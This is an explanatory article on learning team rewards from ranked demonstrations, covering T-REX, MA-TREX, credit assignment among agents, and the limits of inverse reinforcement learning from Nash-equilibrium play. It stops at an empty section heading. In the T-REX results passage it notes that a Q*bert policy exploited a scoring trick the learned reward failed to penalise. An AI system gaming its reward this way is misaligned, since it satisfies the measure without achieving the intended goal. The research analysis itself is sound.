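# Learning a team's reward from ranked joint behaviour, and dividing the credit among its agents

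## Background: rewards learned from rankings, and teams as Markov games

Reward learning from ranked behaviour is a family of machine-learning methods that infer the goal of a task from recordings of attempts at it, which a judge has ranked from worse to better, so nobody has to write the goal down as a formula. The methods fit a numerical score that reproduces the judge's ranking, and an agent then trains to maximise that score. Most of this work concerns a single agent, such as a simulated robot or a video-game player. In the multi-agent version, the judge ranks recordings of a whole team, and the methods infer what the team as a whole should achieve.

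In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward, a number the agent receives at each step. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions from all or part of a run. Its return is the sum of its rewards, often with a discount factor γ that shrinks each reward for every step of delay.

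*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the example of a corridor with three cells, L, M and R. The agent tries to step left or right, which succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it where it is. Entering R gives a reward of 1, and nothing else gives a reward. Once the agent reaches R, it stays there. With γ = 0.9, the trajectory L, M, R has a return of 0.9, because the reward comes on the second step and is discounted once. If one step fails, as in L, M, M, R, the return is 0.81. The best policy is to always try to step right, which has an expected return of about 0.86 from L.

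### Why a learner inherits its demonstrator's mistakes

In the corridor the reward is given. For a household chore, or for a game character that players should enjoy meeting, a designer may find it very hard to write one. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the other end: it takes observed behaviour and searches for a reward function that explains it, which an agent can then optimise. (The simpler alternative, behavioural cloning, copies the demonstrator's action in each state and infers no reward at all.)

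Many different rewards can explain any given behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal, so it fits whatever the demonstrator did. Algorithms therefore need a further assumption, usually that the demonstrator acts nearly optimally. Suppose the demonstrator in the corridor dawdles at M before moving on. An algorithm that treats the dawdling as near-optimal has to make M rewarding, and an agent trained on that reward will dawdle too. As Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) argue in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, standard methods look for a reward that justifies the demonstrations, which ties the learner's performance to the demonstrator's.

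*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 teleporting portals. Each demonstrator knew how to use just one portal, so twenty demonstrators together covered them all. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that fits a reward by likelihood, hardly improved as demonstrators were added. Its error, measured as how far the truly optimal behaviour falls short of the best possible under the learned reward, was 0.564 with one demonstrator and 0.550 with twenty. Likelihood fitting tends to give high reward to whatever is common in the data, and at any given portal nearly all the demonstrators did the wrong thing. The paper's own method brought the error down from 0.389 to 0.043, but it requires an upper bound on how far each demonstrator falls short of the optimum,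 which may be unknown in practice. Learning from rankings instead requires a judge who can tell the better attempt from the worse, even if every attempt is poor.

### From comparisons to a reward

To learn from a ranking, one needs a rule that connects returns to comparisons. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and was first a model of paired comparisons in general. It takes the log-odds of preferring one trajectory to another to be the difference between their returns. For trajectories with returns G₁ and G₂ this gives

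P(first preferred) = exp(G₁) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂)).

With predicted returns of 4 and 2, the probability is 54.6 / (54.6 + 7.4), or 0.88. Returns of 14 and 12 give the same result because the probability depends only on the difference. Christiano and colleagues, who applied the model to short clips of agents' behaviour in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings is used to estimate who will win. The model also allows for error by the judge, who will pick the worse trajectory about one time in eight when the gap is 2.

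Brown and colleagues built their algorithm, Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX), on this formula. It starts from a set of demonstrations ranked from worst to best. A neural network predicts the reward of each state, and summing these rewards along a trajectory gives a predicted return. The Bradley–Terry formula turns two predicted returns into a probability that one trajectory beats the other. Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, which for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the trajectory the judge ranked higher (the pairwise cross-entropy). In the example above, the loss is about 0.13 if the judge preferred the trajectory with return 4, and about 2.13 if the judge preferred the other. This step treats reward learning as classifying pairs, and it needs neither the demonstrator's actions nor access to the environment.

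A dozen demonstrations yield only 66 pairs, too few to train a network on images. T-REX therefore cuts the trajectories into snippets and compares those, giving each snippet the rank of its trajectory. For most of the Atari video games in the study, Brown and colleagues drew 6,000 pairs of snippets, each 50 to 100 observations long. The inherited ranks are sometimes wrong, since a bad trajectory can contain a good stretch, so they took the snippet from the better trajectory no earlier in the game than the one from the worse trajectory. Finally, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a policy on the learned reward, with no further input from the judge.

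A learned reward can fit every ranking in the data and still lead to useless behaviour if the data lack the recordings that would rule it out. In the corridor, take three recordings of four states each, ranked from best to worst: L M R R, then L M M R, then L L M M. If each recording's return is the sum of its state scores, the first comparison forces R to score higher than M and the second forces R to score higher than L, which rules out the all-zero reward. But the ranking doesn't determine whether L or M scores higher. Scores of 0 for L, −10 for M and 1 for R give returns of −8, −19 and −20, which reproduce the ranking. An agent trained on these scores for runs of the same length would get its highest return, 0, by never leaving L. A fourth recording of an agent that stays in L throughout, judged equal to the third, would rule out these scores by forcing L and M to score the same.

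### What T-REX showed, and where the approach went

In 2019, Brown and colleagues trained T-REX on 12 weak demonstrations for each of eight Atari games and hid the score from the network. The resulting policy beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled its score in four. In Breakout, the best demonstration scored 32 and T-REX averaged 221. Two imitation methods given the same or better demonstrations mostly scored below the average demonstration.

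T-REX failed in Hero, where it scored 0 against 13,235 for the best demonstration. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games, so the policy did better than its demonstrators but still did not win. The largest gain, in Q*bert, came with a learned reward that tracked the true score poorly. The policy had found a repeatable trick for scoring points that appears in none of the demonstrations. High scores are therefore weak evidence that the network has recovered the intended goal.

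In most of these experiments, the rankings also came from the true game score, which a real user would not have. Brown and colleagues therefore tested T-REX with imperfect rankings. On a simulated hopping robot, it performed reasonably well until about 15% of the pairwise comparisons were wrong. For the Atari games, paid workers compared videos of the demonstrations and agreed with the true score in 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX trained on their labels still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games.

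*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) proves a sufficient condition for a learned policy to outperform the demonstrator when the reward is a weighted sum of features. The condition is that the demonstrator's shortfall from the optimum exceeds the sum of two terms. The first measures how far the learned policy's behaviour is from optimal behaviour. The second is 2ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the largest error of the learned reward in any state. With γ = 0.9 the second term is 20ε, so even a small error in the reward makes the condition much harder to meet. The condition is easier to meet when the demonstrator is poor. The same paper introduces D-REX, which does not need a judge to rank the demonstrations. It clones the demonstrator's policy, adds increasing amounts of noise to the clone, and assumes that noisier runs are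 worse.

Later work has kept T-REX's way of learning a reward from rankings and changed the steps around it. *TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) addresses a problem at the games company Electronic Arts, which has large stores of recorded play but no reward function for them. The method ranks a subset of the recordings, learns a reward from it with T-REX, uses that reward to label the whole store, and trains a policy on the labelled data without running the game. Across twelve robot-locomotion datasets and one from a 3D game, its total score was 1,051.9, against 1,026.4 for the same training with the true reward. That gap is smaller than the spread between runs, so the learned reward seems to have worked about as well as the true one. Ranking 5% of the recordings was often enough, which for one dataset meant ten trajectories. However, the rankings again came from true returns,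 and the main scores use whichever number of ranked trajectories had worked best in preliminary runs.

Researchers have also used comparisons to learn rewards from much larger datasets and for other kinds of agent. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained a reward model on over a million trajectories from 21 types of robot, combining estimates of progress within a recording with comparisons between recordings. The comparisons let them use failed attempts, in which the robot's progress at each moment is hard to judge. In their robot-learning tests, using the model gave success rates 2.4 to 4.5 times those of the best alternative. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) applies T-REX to ranked records of AI agents' work to obtain a reward for each step.

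T-REX fixes its reward before the policy starts to learn. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that the agent may then reach states that the demonstrations never contained, where no data supports the reward. Kim and colleagues prove that an estimator of the T-REX type can keep a constant error on datasets where their own method's error comes arbitrarily close to zero. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, object that a choice between two trajectories provides only one bit of information and gives a judge who dislikes both no way to say so. They instead ask people for ratings on a scale, and learn a reward whose returns fall in the same order as the ratings. They tested the method with only eight human raters, but they cite a review of the literature from 2012 to 2024 which found that fewer than half of the proposed preference-based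 algorithms had been tried on anyone other than their authors.

### From one agent to a team

A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, models several agents acting in the same environment. According to Garrido-Merchán, it differs from a Markov decision process in two ways. The agents act simultaneously, so the single action becomes a joint action with one component from each agent, and the single reward becomes a list of rewards, one per agent. The states and the discount are the same, but the next state now depends on the joint action. If an agent's partners keep their policies fixed, that agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, with its partners as part of the environment. If its partners are also learning, that environment keeps changing.

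In a team, all the entries in the list are equal, so there is a single team reward, a number assigned to the global state (the situation of the whole team and its surroundings) or to that state together with the joint action. A joint trajectory is the record of every agent's states and actions, and the team return is the sum of the team rewards along it. A central controller that sees everything and picks the joint action has a single-agent problem with a large set of actions. For example, five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions.

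The equivalence stops once the agents choose separately. Garrido-Merchán gives a two-agent game in which both receive the number in the cell they jointly pick:

| | Second agent: 0 | Second agent: 1 | Second agent: 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent: 0** | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| **First agent: 1** | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| **First agent: 2** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The controller takes the 10. But an agent whose partner is still choosing at random expects −3.33 from action 0, −4.67 from action 1 and 1.33 from action 2. Both agents therefore learn to choose action 2 and receive 4. That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. The agents had the exact reward and still missed the best result, so when a team trained on a learned reward does badly, errors in that reward may not be the cause.

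Members of real teams rarely see the global state. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) describes the standard model for this setting, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. Each agent receives its own partial observation and acts on its own history of observations and actions, while the team receives one joint reward. Finding the best set of policies is far harder in the worst case than in the fully observed problem, and the computation required grows roughly doubly exponentially.

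Most current methods ease this by using more information in training than the agents will have later, which is called centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, a critic estimates how good a joint action is from the global state and all agents' actions. Once deployed, each agent chooses its actions from its own observations and any messages it may receive. The critic is then no longer used, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Amato traces the idea to work on team decisions in the 1950s and remarks that nobody has defined it formally. He applies the term to any use, during learning, of information that the agents will lack when they act.

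A learned reward fits this arrangement well because it is needed only during training. It can therefore score global states that no single agent ever sees, as it does in MA-TREX, the 2020 algorithm that extended T-REX to teams. The Bradley–Terry formula still applies, with team returns in place of the single agent's returns, so a joint ranking, an ordering of whole joint trajectories, trains the network as before. But the judge now ranks the behaviour of the team rather than that of one agent. If two agents are in the corridor and the team succeeds only when both stand in R, a recording in which one goes straight there while the other dawdles ranks low, and the low rank applies to both. From enough such rankings, a learner may recover the team's goal. Ranking teams rather than individuals raises the further question of how much the learner can also infer about each agent's contribution, and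 what the recordings would have to contain for it to learn either.

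## Estimating a team return over global states

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2020) extend T-REX in *MA-TREX*, which they present as the first method to infer the goal of a multi-agent task from a small set of ranked, imperfect demonstrations. MA-TREX keeps T-REX's two steps but changes the reward network's input and who receives its output.

### One score for the whole team

For a team of N agents, MA-TREX joins the agents' individual states into one global state, S = (s₁, s₂, …, s_N). A single neural network maps S to a number, r(S), and the predicted team return is the sum of r(S) over a joint trajectory. The network is trained with the same pairwise loss as T-REX to give higher-ranked trajectories higher returns. Training raises r(S) for global states that appear mostly in the better trajectories and lowers it for those that appear mostly in the worse ones. If a state appears equally often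 in both trajectories of a pair, its contributions cancel out. Like T-REX, MA-TREX also compares segments of trajectories.

Their terminology can mislead. They call r(S) the "team return", although it scores a single moment. In standard terms r(S) is a team reward.

One of the tasks in their experiments, cooperative communication, shows why the network needs the joint state. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) used this task to test their own training method in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*. A speaker sees the colour of the target landmark but cannot move. A listener can move and can see three coloured landmarks, but cannot see which one is the target. To tell whether the listener is in a good position, the network needs the listener's location, which is only in the listener's state, and the target's colour, which is only in the speaker's.

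The score leaves out actions. That does little harm when the goal concerns where the agents are, as in the tasks Huang and colleagues chose. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) simulates a phone production line where it would matter. There the state records the capacity of three workstations and how many jobs are waiting at each. Each agent runs one station at low, medium or high speed, and the true reward subtracts a penalty for the energy those speeds use. A score based on queue lengths alone could reflect that penalty only to the extent that queue lengths correlate with the stations' speeds.

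In the second step, every agent learns to maximise the discounted sum of r(S), and all agents receive the same reward, whatever each one did. Lowe and colleagues had already found that this can make learning hard even with the true reward. Several standard algorithms failed on their cooperative communication task, where the listener learned to ignore the speaker and moved to the middle of the landmarks. They explain that the speaker is penalised even when it names the right colour if the listener goes the wrong way. Their own algorithm, multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG), trains each agent with a separate centralised critic, and with it the listener reached the target 84.0% of the time. MA-TREX uses MADDPG for its second step, so it relies on the critics to divide the credit among the agents.

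### Three agents and three landmarks

Suppose three agents should cover three landmarks, and the network has learned to score each global state by the number of landmarks with an agent on them. In one recording, the team covers 1, then 2, then 3 landmarks, which gives a return of 6. In another, it covers 1, then 1, then 2, for a return of 4.

If two agents swapped roles throughout the first recording, the team would still cover 1, 2 and 3 landmarks, and the return would still be 6. At the last step there are six ways to place three agents on three landmarks, and all six score 3. The second recording's return of 4 doesn't show which agent was at fault. One agent may have wandered off, or two may have headed for the same landmark and got in each other's way. An agent that stood on its landmark from the first step receives the same 1, 1 and 2 as an agent that never reached one, because the score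 depends on the arrangement of the whole team and doesn't rate individual agents.

The real version of this task has nearly the same symmetry. In its current release, Farama Foundation's *Simple Spread*, the shared part of the reward depends on the distance from each landmark to the closest agent, according to the documentation. Each agent also loses 1 point, before weighting, for each of its own collisions. A learned team reward can give low scores to states in which two agents collide, but the third agent then loses as much as the two that hit each other. The true reward also works this way in some other versions of the task. The version in *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025), for example, gives all agents the same reward, including any collision penalties.

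The design of MA-TREX does not guarantee that its network will respect the symmetry, because the network receives the agents' states in a fixed order and has to learn from examples that the order is irrelevant. If agent 1 took the leftmost landmark in most of the good recordings, the network could give that arrangement a higher score, although the judge had no such preference. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which learns rewards from comparisons on some of the same tasks, warns of a similar shortcut. Expert teams often follow a fixed pattern from the start of an episode, such as a particular opening message, and a reward model can learn to recognise experts by that pattern instead of by what they achieve.

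The labels also don't determine how the score is spread over time. A network that gave the first recording 0, 0 and 6 would produce the same return as one that gave it 1, 2 and 3. Comparing shorter stretches rules out some of these possibilities, but not all. The 2024 paper found that learned rewards tended to bunch into spikes at a few time steps, which gives a policy little guidance in between. To reduce this, it adds a penalty for sudden jumps in reward between neighbouring steps. The penalty improved the team's return from −22.21 to −20.82 on the landmark task, and from −21.86 to −18.89 on the reference task, in which two agents guide each other. It did not improve the return on the study's other two tasks.

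### Ranking the team's own attempts

A reward learned from poor demonstrations may not extend far beyond them, because the network has never seen good play. Huang and colleagues therefore added an iterative version, which goes as follows:

1. Learn a reward from the ranked demonstrations and start training the team on it.
2. Record joint trajectories that the team produces during this training.
3. Ask a person to rank the new recordings.
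4. Train a new reward network on them, starting from the first half of the previous network.
5. Combine the new reward with the earlier ones, train the team on the combination, and return to step 2.

The reuse in step 4 follows a common practice in image classification. Huang and colleagues think of the first half of the network as extracting features from the global state and the second half as evaluating them. Since the task stays the same from round to round, they keep the features and relearn the evaluation. This lets each later round use 500 labelled pairs instead of the initial 1,500, so three rounds require 2,500 in all. They didn't compare the inherited network with one trained from scratch on the same 500 pairs, so it is unclear how much the inheritance contributes.

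After k rounds, the team trains on the weighted sum

R(S) = w₁r₁(S) + w₂r₂(S) + … + w_k r_k(S),

where the latest reward always has a weight of 0.5 and the earlier ones share the other half. The latest gets the most weight because the recordings behind it are usually better. The older networks probably still help, since they learned from the clumsy early play that later recordings contain less of.

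The weights alone do not determine how much each network influences the combined reward, because a ranking does not fix a reward's scale. Multiplying all the landmark scores by ten changes the returns from 6 and 4 to 60 and 40. The order stays the same, but the loss falls from 0.13 to almost nothing. Two networks trained in different rounds can easily end up on different scales. If one network's scores vary ten times as much as the other's, it has about ten elevenths of the influence even when the weights are equal. In their robot experiments with T-REX, Brown and colleagues removed such differences by dividing each of five reward networks' outputs by its standard deviation before averaging them. Huang and colleagues do not describe such a step.

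Iterative MA-TREX also loses an advantage of T-REX, which needs rankings only at the start. The earlier method of Christiano and colleagues required thousands of labels while the policy was learning. Iterative MA-TREX falls between the two, since it needs a batch of new labels in every round. Huang and colleagues suggest removing the need for these extra labels in future work. D-REX already worked without human labels for a single agent.

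Newer methods still collect judgements in rounds. *M3HF* (2025), which adjusts agents' rewards in response to human feedback, limits people to five interventions during training. Mu and colleagues collect new comparisons throughout training, but a script supplies them. *O-MAPL* (2025) instead trains the agents' policies from a fixed set of comparisons, without a separate reward model.

### Experiments on three particle tasks

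Huang and colleagues tested MA-TREX on three cooperative tasks from a family of simple simulations in which disc-shaped agents move around a flat world. The simulations, which Lowe and colleagues released in 2017, are still a standard test. In the current collection, the Farama Foundation's *MPE*, agents and landmarks start at random positions and an episode lasts 25 steps by default.

- In cooperative navigation, three agents must cover three landmarks without colliding.
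- In cooperative communication, the speaker must guide the listener to the right landmark.
- In cooperative reference, two agents each act as both speaker and listener, because each knows the other's target but not its own.

The demonstrators were teams that MADDPG had trained on the true reward. Huang and colleagues stopped this training after 500, 1,000 and 1,500 steps to obtain demonstrators of three different standards, and collected 1,500 labelled pairs of trajectories at each stage. They do not define a step. If it were a single move in the simulation, 500 steps would amount to 20 episodes, whereas Lowe and colleagues plotted learning on these tasks over 25,000 episodes. Since the 1,500-step demonstrators were close to optimal, a step presumably covers much more experience than one move. (In the T-REX robot experiments, 500 training steps meant 64,000 simulation steps.)

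After training a team on the learned reward, Huang and colleagues measured its average true reward over 500 episodes. They report the results as graphs, without a table of figures. The first graph covers two of the tasks and a single round of reward learning:

| Demonstrator's training | MA-TREX team compared with its demonstrator |
|---|---|
| 500 steps | Clearly better on one task; on navigation, the demonstrations were too poor for any method to work well |
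| 1,000 steps | Clearly better on both tasks |
| 1,500 steps | No significant improvement, since the demonstrator was already close to optimal |

The success at 500 steps was probably on cooperative communication. Cooperative navigation appears twice in the sentence that reports the successes, which must be a mistake.

One would expect this pattern if the network had learned something real about the goal. It has little to learn from when the recordings contain hardly any good play, and near-perfect recordings leave the new team little room to improve. Between these extremes, the network learns how the better recordings differ from the worse ones, and the new team goes further in the same direction.

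The iterative version did better. In navigation and reference with the weakest demonstrators, a single round improved performance but left it far below that of a team trained on the true reward. Within three rounds, MA-TREX reached very high performance on all three tasks at every stage. Huang and colleagues also plotted predicted returns against true ones and found that the correlation strengthened each round. This is more direct evidence of a good learned reward than high scores alone, which T-REX also achieved in Q*bert with a poor reward. However, each later round added both new labels and recordings of better play. The experiments do not separate the effects of the two, for instance by using the extra 1,000 labels on the original demonstrators.

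Huang and colleagues also compared MA-TREX with two methods that learn from unranked demonstrations. MA-GAIL, from *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018), imitates the demonstrators, and MA-AIRL, from Yu, Song and Ermon's *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), infers rewards from expert play. Neither usually did much better than its demonstrator, and MA-TREX outperformed both even in navigation with the weakest demonstrators. However, only MA-TREX was given information about which recordings were better, so the result supports the value of a ranking more than it supports MA-TREX's way of using one.

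### Simulated demonstrators and absent judges

The initial demonstrations all came from teams trained on the true reward, which a user of MA-TREX would not have. Human demonstrations of teamwork are hard to obtain. *R2BC* (2025), a study of imitation learning for robot teams, notes that such demonstrations need either one operator per robot or a complex remote-control system. It also describes coordinated demonstrations from a trained team as unrealistic data. *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that one person often cannot steer several agents at once.

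This is less of a problem for a method based on rankings than for one based on imitation. In principle, the first recordings could come from an untrained team, and the iterative version could continue from there. Huang and colleagues did not try this, and their result with the weakest demonstrators in navigation suggests that the first round would achieve little.

The source of the labels is also uncertain. Huang and colleagues write that the labels follow the ranking of the trajectories rather than the true rewards, but they don't mention any people doing the ranking, and they report no test with mistaken labels. Human judges might disagree with the true reward in systematic ways. For example, agents and landmarks start at random positions, so some teams begin with every landmark nearby. A sum of state scores fully rewards such a team for its luck, whereas a person might prefer a team that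 coped well with a bad start. If that judgement depends on how the episode began, no choice of r(S) can fully reproduce it unless the later states still reveal the starting positions.

### What grows with the size of the team

The experiments used teams of two and three agents. The most obvious effect of a larger team is a larger input to the network. In the current release of cooperative navigation, each of three agents observes 18 numbers, and the Farama Foundation gives the size of the full state as 54. Each observation includes the relative positions of all landmarks and all other agents, so it also grows with the team. With N agents and N landmarks, each observation has 6N numbers, and the N observations together have 6N². Six agents thus produce an input of 216 numbers, four times as many as three agents. Much of this is repetition, since every observation includes the positions of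 the same landmarks, relative to a different agent. MADDPG's critics take all the agents' observations and actions, so their input grows in the same way.

In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) learn one shared network from ranked team episodes and add new rankings during training, as in MA-TREX. But their network scores one agent's observation and action at a time, so its input stays the same size however many agents there are. In one version, the scores of all agents over the whole episode add up to the return that the ranking constrains. They tested the method in a single game, in which five agents harvest apples that regrow more slowly when few are left nearby, and used a formula to generate the rankings.

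As agents are added, the number of situations the rankings must cover grows much faster than the input. Suppose a coarse map divides the world of the particle tasks into ten regions. Three agents can then occupy 1,000 combinations of regions, and six can occupy a million. The 1,500 initial pairs contain at most 3,000 recordings of 25 steps each, or 75,000 global states. That is plenty for three agents, but for six it covers less than a tenth of the combinations, even if the landmarks stay fixed. A network can generalise from the combinations in its training data, but it has to do so over more of the space with each added agent. The ordering problem also gets worse, because three agents can stand on three landmarks in six ways, while six agents can stand on six landmarks in 720.

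Later experiments on the landmark task used far more data but gave mixed results for larger teams. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* used 38,400 trajectories and ten times as many pairs, with simulated judges. With four agents, the trained team's return per agent was −31.13, compared with −50.83 for agents moving at random. With seven agents, the trained team did worse than the random agents, at −25.48 compared with −23.62. The learned reward may not be the cause, because this method also had to learn its policies from fixed recordings, and it kept its default settings as the team grew. Mu and colleagues trained teams of three to six agents on the same task and matched the results of training on the true reward, but their simulated judges assessed each agent separately.

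At 15 seconds per pair, a human judge needs more than six hours to make 1,500 comparisons, and another two for each later round of 500. These times assume that the judge can take in the whole team at a glance. Mu and colleagues argue that people cannot do so when a team is large or its members have different roles, and that their judgments then become unreliable. In their experiments, a single reward model for the whole team did worse than separate models for each agent, but they chose the team's label at random whenever the simulated judges of the individual agents disagreed. The result shows how much such confusion would harm the team model, but not how often real judges would be confused.

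Some joint behaviour is hard to rank even for a judge who sees everything. *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which uses a language model as the judge, describes a team of two in which one agent does something useful while the other does something harmful. The effects offset each other, so the judge has no clear reason to rank the new state above or below the old one. In the landmark task, this happens when one agent reaches an empty landmark just as another leaves the one it was covering. The number of covered landmarks and the score both stay the same.

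## Why behaviour at a Nash equilibrium is hard to interpret

MA-GAIL and MA-AIRL, the two methods that MA-TREX outperformed, learn from unranked recordings, so they need another assumption to connect the recorded behaviour to a reward. The usual assumption is that a single agent acts nearly optimally, and that several agents play a Nash equilibrium or something close to one. A learner can infer far less about the reward from equilibrium play than from near-optimal behaviour, because a team can be at an equilibrium and still do badly.

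### What an equilibrium rules out

Let π be the joint policy, πᵢ agent i's part of it, and π₋ᵢ the policies of all the other agents. Let Vᵢ(s) be the return that agent i can expect from state s. Then π is a Nash equilibrium if

Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(s; π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

for every agent i, every state s and every alternative policy π′ᵢ. The other agents' policies are the same on both sides. The condition therefore covers only unilateral deviations, in which one agent changes its policy while the others keep theirs.

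With a single agent, the equilibrium condition is ordinary optimality, meaning that the policy does at least as well as every alternative. With a team, equilibrium is a much weaker condition than optimality. If each agent chooses once, the earlier team of five agents with ten actions each has 100,000 joint actions. The best of these is at least as good as the other 99,999. An equilibrium joint action only has to be at least as good as the 45 that differ from it in one agent's choice, nine for each agent, so the remaining 99,954 could all be better.

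Equilibria of the same game can also differ in value, whereas all optimal policies of a single agent have the same value. For example, Garrido-Merchán's three-action game has equilibria with values of 10, 6 and 4. Seeing a team at an equilibrium therefore doesn't show a learner how that equilibrium's value compares with the others.

*Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lin, Adams and Beling, 2018) poses five inference problems for two-player games, each with an explicit assumption about how the players behave. In one, the players cooperate to maximise their total value. In another, they play a Nash equilibrium that also maximises total value. When the players share one reward, these two assumptions coincide, because no player can gain by deviating alone from the best joint policy. Both are then wrong for a team that has settled on an equilibrium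 with lower total value.

### Two wrong rewards for a stag hunt

Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the feasible reward set, which they define as all the reward functions under which the observed joint policy is a Nash equilibrium. Their example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose between going after a hare and going after a stag, which takes both of them to catch.

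Suppose a learner sees both hunters choose Stag. The equilibrium condition gives it two inequalities. Player 1 must get at least as much from (Stag, Stag) as from (Hare, Stag), and player 2 at least as much from (Stag, Stag) as from (Stag, Hare). These involve four of the game's eight payoffs, and the other four can be anything. Freihaut and Ramponi give two feasible reconstructions, shown here beside the true payoffs that they use later in the paper:

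| Player 1, player 2 | True payoffs | Reconstruction 1 | Reconstruction 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, Stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Stag, Hare | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Hare, Stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Hare, Hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The true game has two equilibria in which nobody randomises, (Stag, Stag) and (Hare, Hare). If only one hunter switches, that hunter's payoff drops from 3 to 0 in the first and from 1 to 0 in the second.

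In Reconstruction 1, Stag is the better choice whatever the other hunter does. It gives a payoff of 2 rather than 0 if the other hunter chooses Stag, and 0 rather than −1 if the other chooses Hare. (Hare, Hare) is therefore no longer an equilibrium, and the hunters no longer have a coordination problem.

Reconstruction 2 also loses the equilibrium at (Hare, Hare), since a player who switches to Stag raises their payoff from −10 to −1, but it gains two equilibria that are not in the true game. At (Stag, Hare), neither player gains by switching, because player 1's payoff would fall from −1 to −10 and player 2's would stay at 2. The same holds for (Hare, Stag) with the roles reversed. The true game is about cooperation, but in this reconstruction each hunter prefers the new equilibrium in which only the other plays Stag.

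These new equilibria depend on a tie. If both hunters strictly preferred to stay at (Stag, Stag), the one hunting hare at a mixed outcome would switch back to Stag. (Hare, Hare) can stop being an equilibrium even without a tie, so that problem is more general.

Freihaut and Ramponi also derive an explicit form of the feasible rewards for Markov games in which the observed agents do not randomise. Where all the agents follow the equilibrium, agent i's reward must have the form

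Rᵢ(s, a) = Vᵢ(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′),

where a is the joint action, P the probability of the next state s′, and Vᵢ any function of the state. Where agent i alone departs from the equilibrium, the reward is lower than this by some amount Aᵢ(s, a), which cannot be negative. The function Vᵢ allows a learner to move reward between time steps without changing what is optimal, which is also possible with a single agent. The amount Aᵢ is the cost of the deviation.

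The printed formula gives the same expression, without the deduction, for joint actions in which other agents depart from the equilibrium. That can't be right in general, because the Nash condition doesn't restrict those rewards, and they are free in the stag-hunt example. In the game with five agents and ten actions each, the condition leaves 99,954 of the 100,000 values of a shared reward unrestricted.

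Freihaut and Ramponi propose a definition that requires a feasible reward to keep all the equilibria of the original game. It would reject both reconstructions. But to apply it, the learner would have to know every equilibrium of a game whose rewards it is trying to find, and computing even one equilibrium is intractable in general.

### The Nash imitation gap and the data it takes

Because equilibria differ in value, Freihaut and Ramponi judge a learned joint policy π̂ by what its agents could gain by leaving it. Their measure, the Nash imitation gap, uses the true rewards:

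E(π̂) = maxᵢ max over π′ᵢ of [Vᵢ(π′ᵢ, π̂₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π̂)].

The gap is the most any one agent could gain by deviating alone, and it is zero exactly when π̂ is a Nash equilibrium of the true game. Agents trained on Reconstruction 2 could end up at (Stag, Hare). In the true game, player 1 would then gain 1 by switching to Hare and player 2 would gain 3 by switching to Stag, so the gap is 3.

They then ask how many samples a learner needs to keep the gap below ε. Their bound, up to logarithmic factors, is of order

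γ² R²ₘₐₓ |S| ∏ |Aᵢ| / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²),

where |S| is the number of states, Rₘₐₓ the largest possible reward, and ∏ |Aᵢ| the product of the sizes of the agents' action sets. Each further agent with ten actions therefore multiplies the bound by ten. The bound assumes a simulator that the learner can query at any state and joint action. It shows that this many samples are enough, but not that a cleverer method would need as many.

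A one-shot game between two players has no transitions to estimate and requires fewer observations. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of observations needed then grows with the number of actions per player, n, rather than with the n² joint actions. This result needs one further assumption, because exact equilibria can make the feasible set impossible to learn. Suppose player 2 always makes the same choice and player 1 always picks its second action. Player 1's payoff for the second action must then be at least as high as for the first. But if player 1 picks its first action one time in a million, the two payoffs must be exactly equal. The two cases look the same in any realistic sample, but their feasible sets are very different.

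The assumption is that every action a player uses has some minimum probability. If the minimum is 1%, a learner needs about 300 observations to be 95% sure of seeing a given action at least once. Barbara and colleagues point out that even with the right set of payoffs, a team trained on recovered payoffs may reach an equilibrium that performs arbitrarily badly in the true game, unless something ensures that the equilibrium is unique.

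### When a team settles for less

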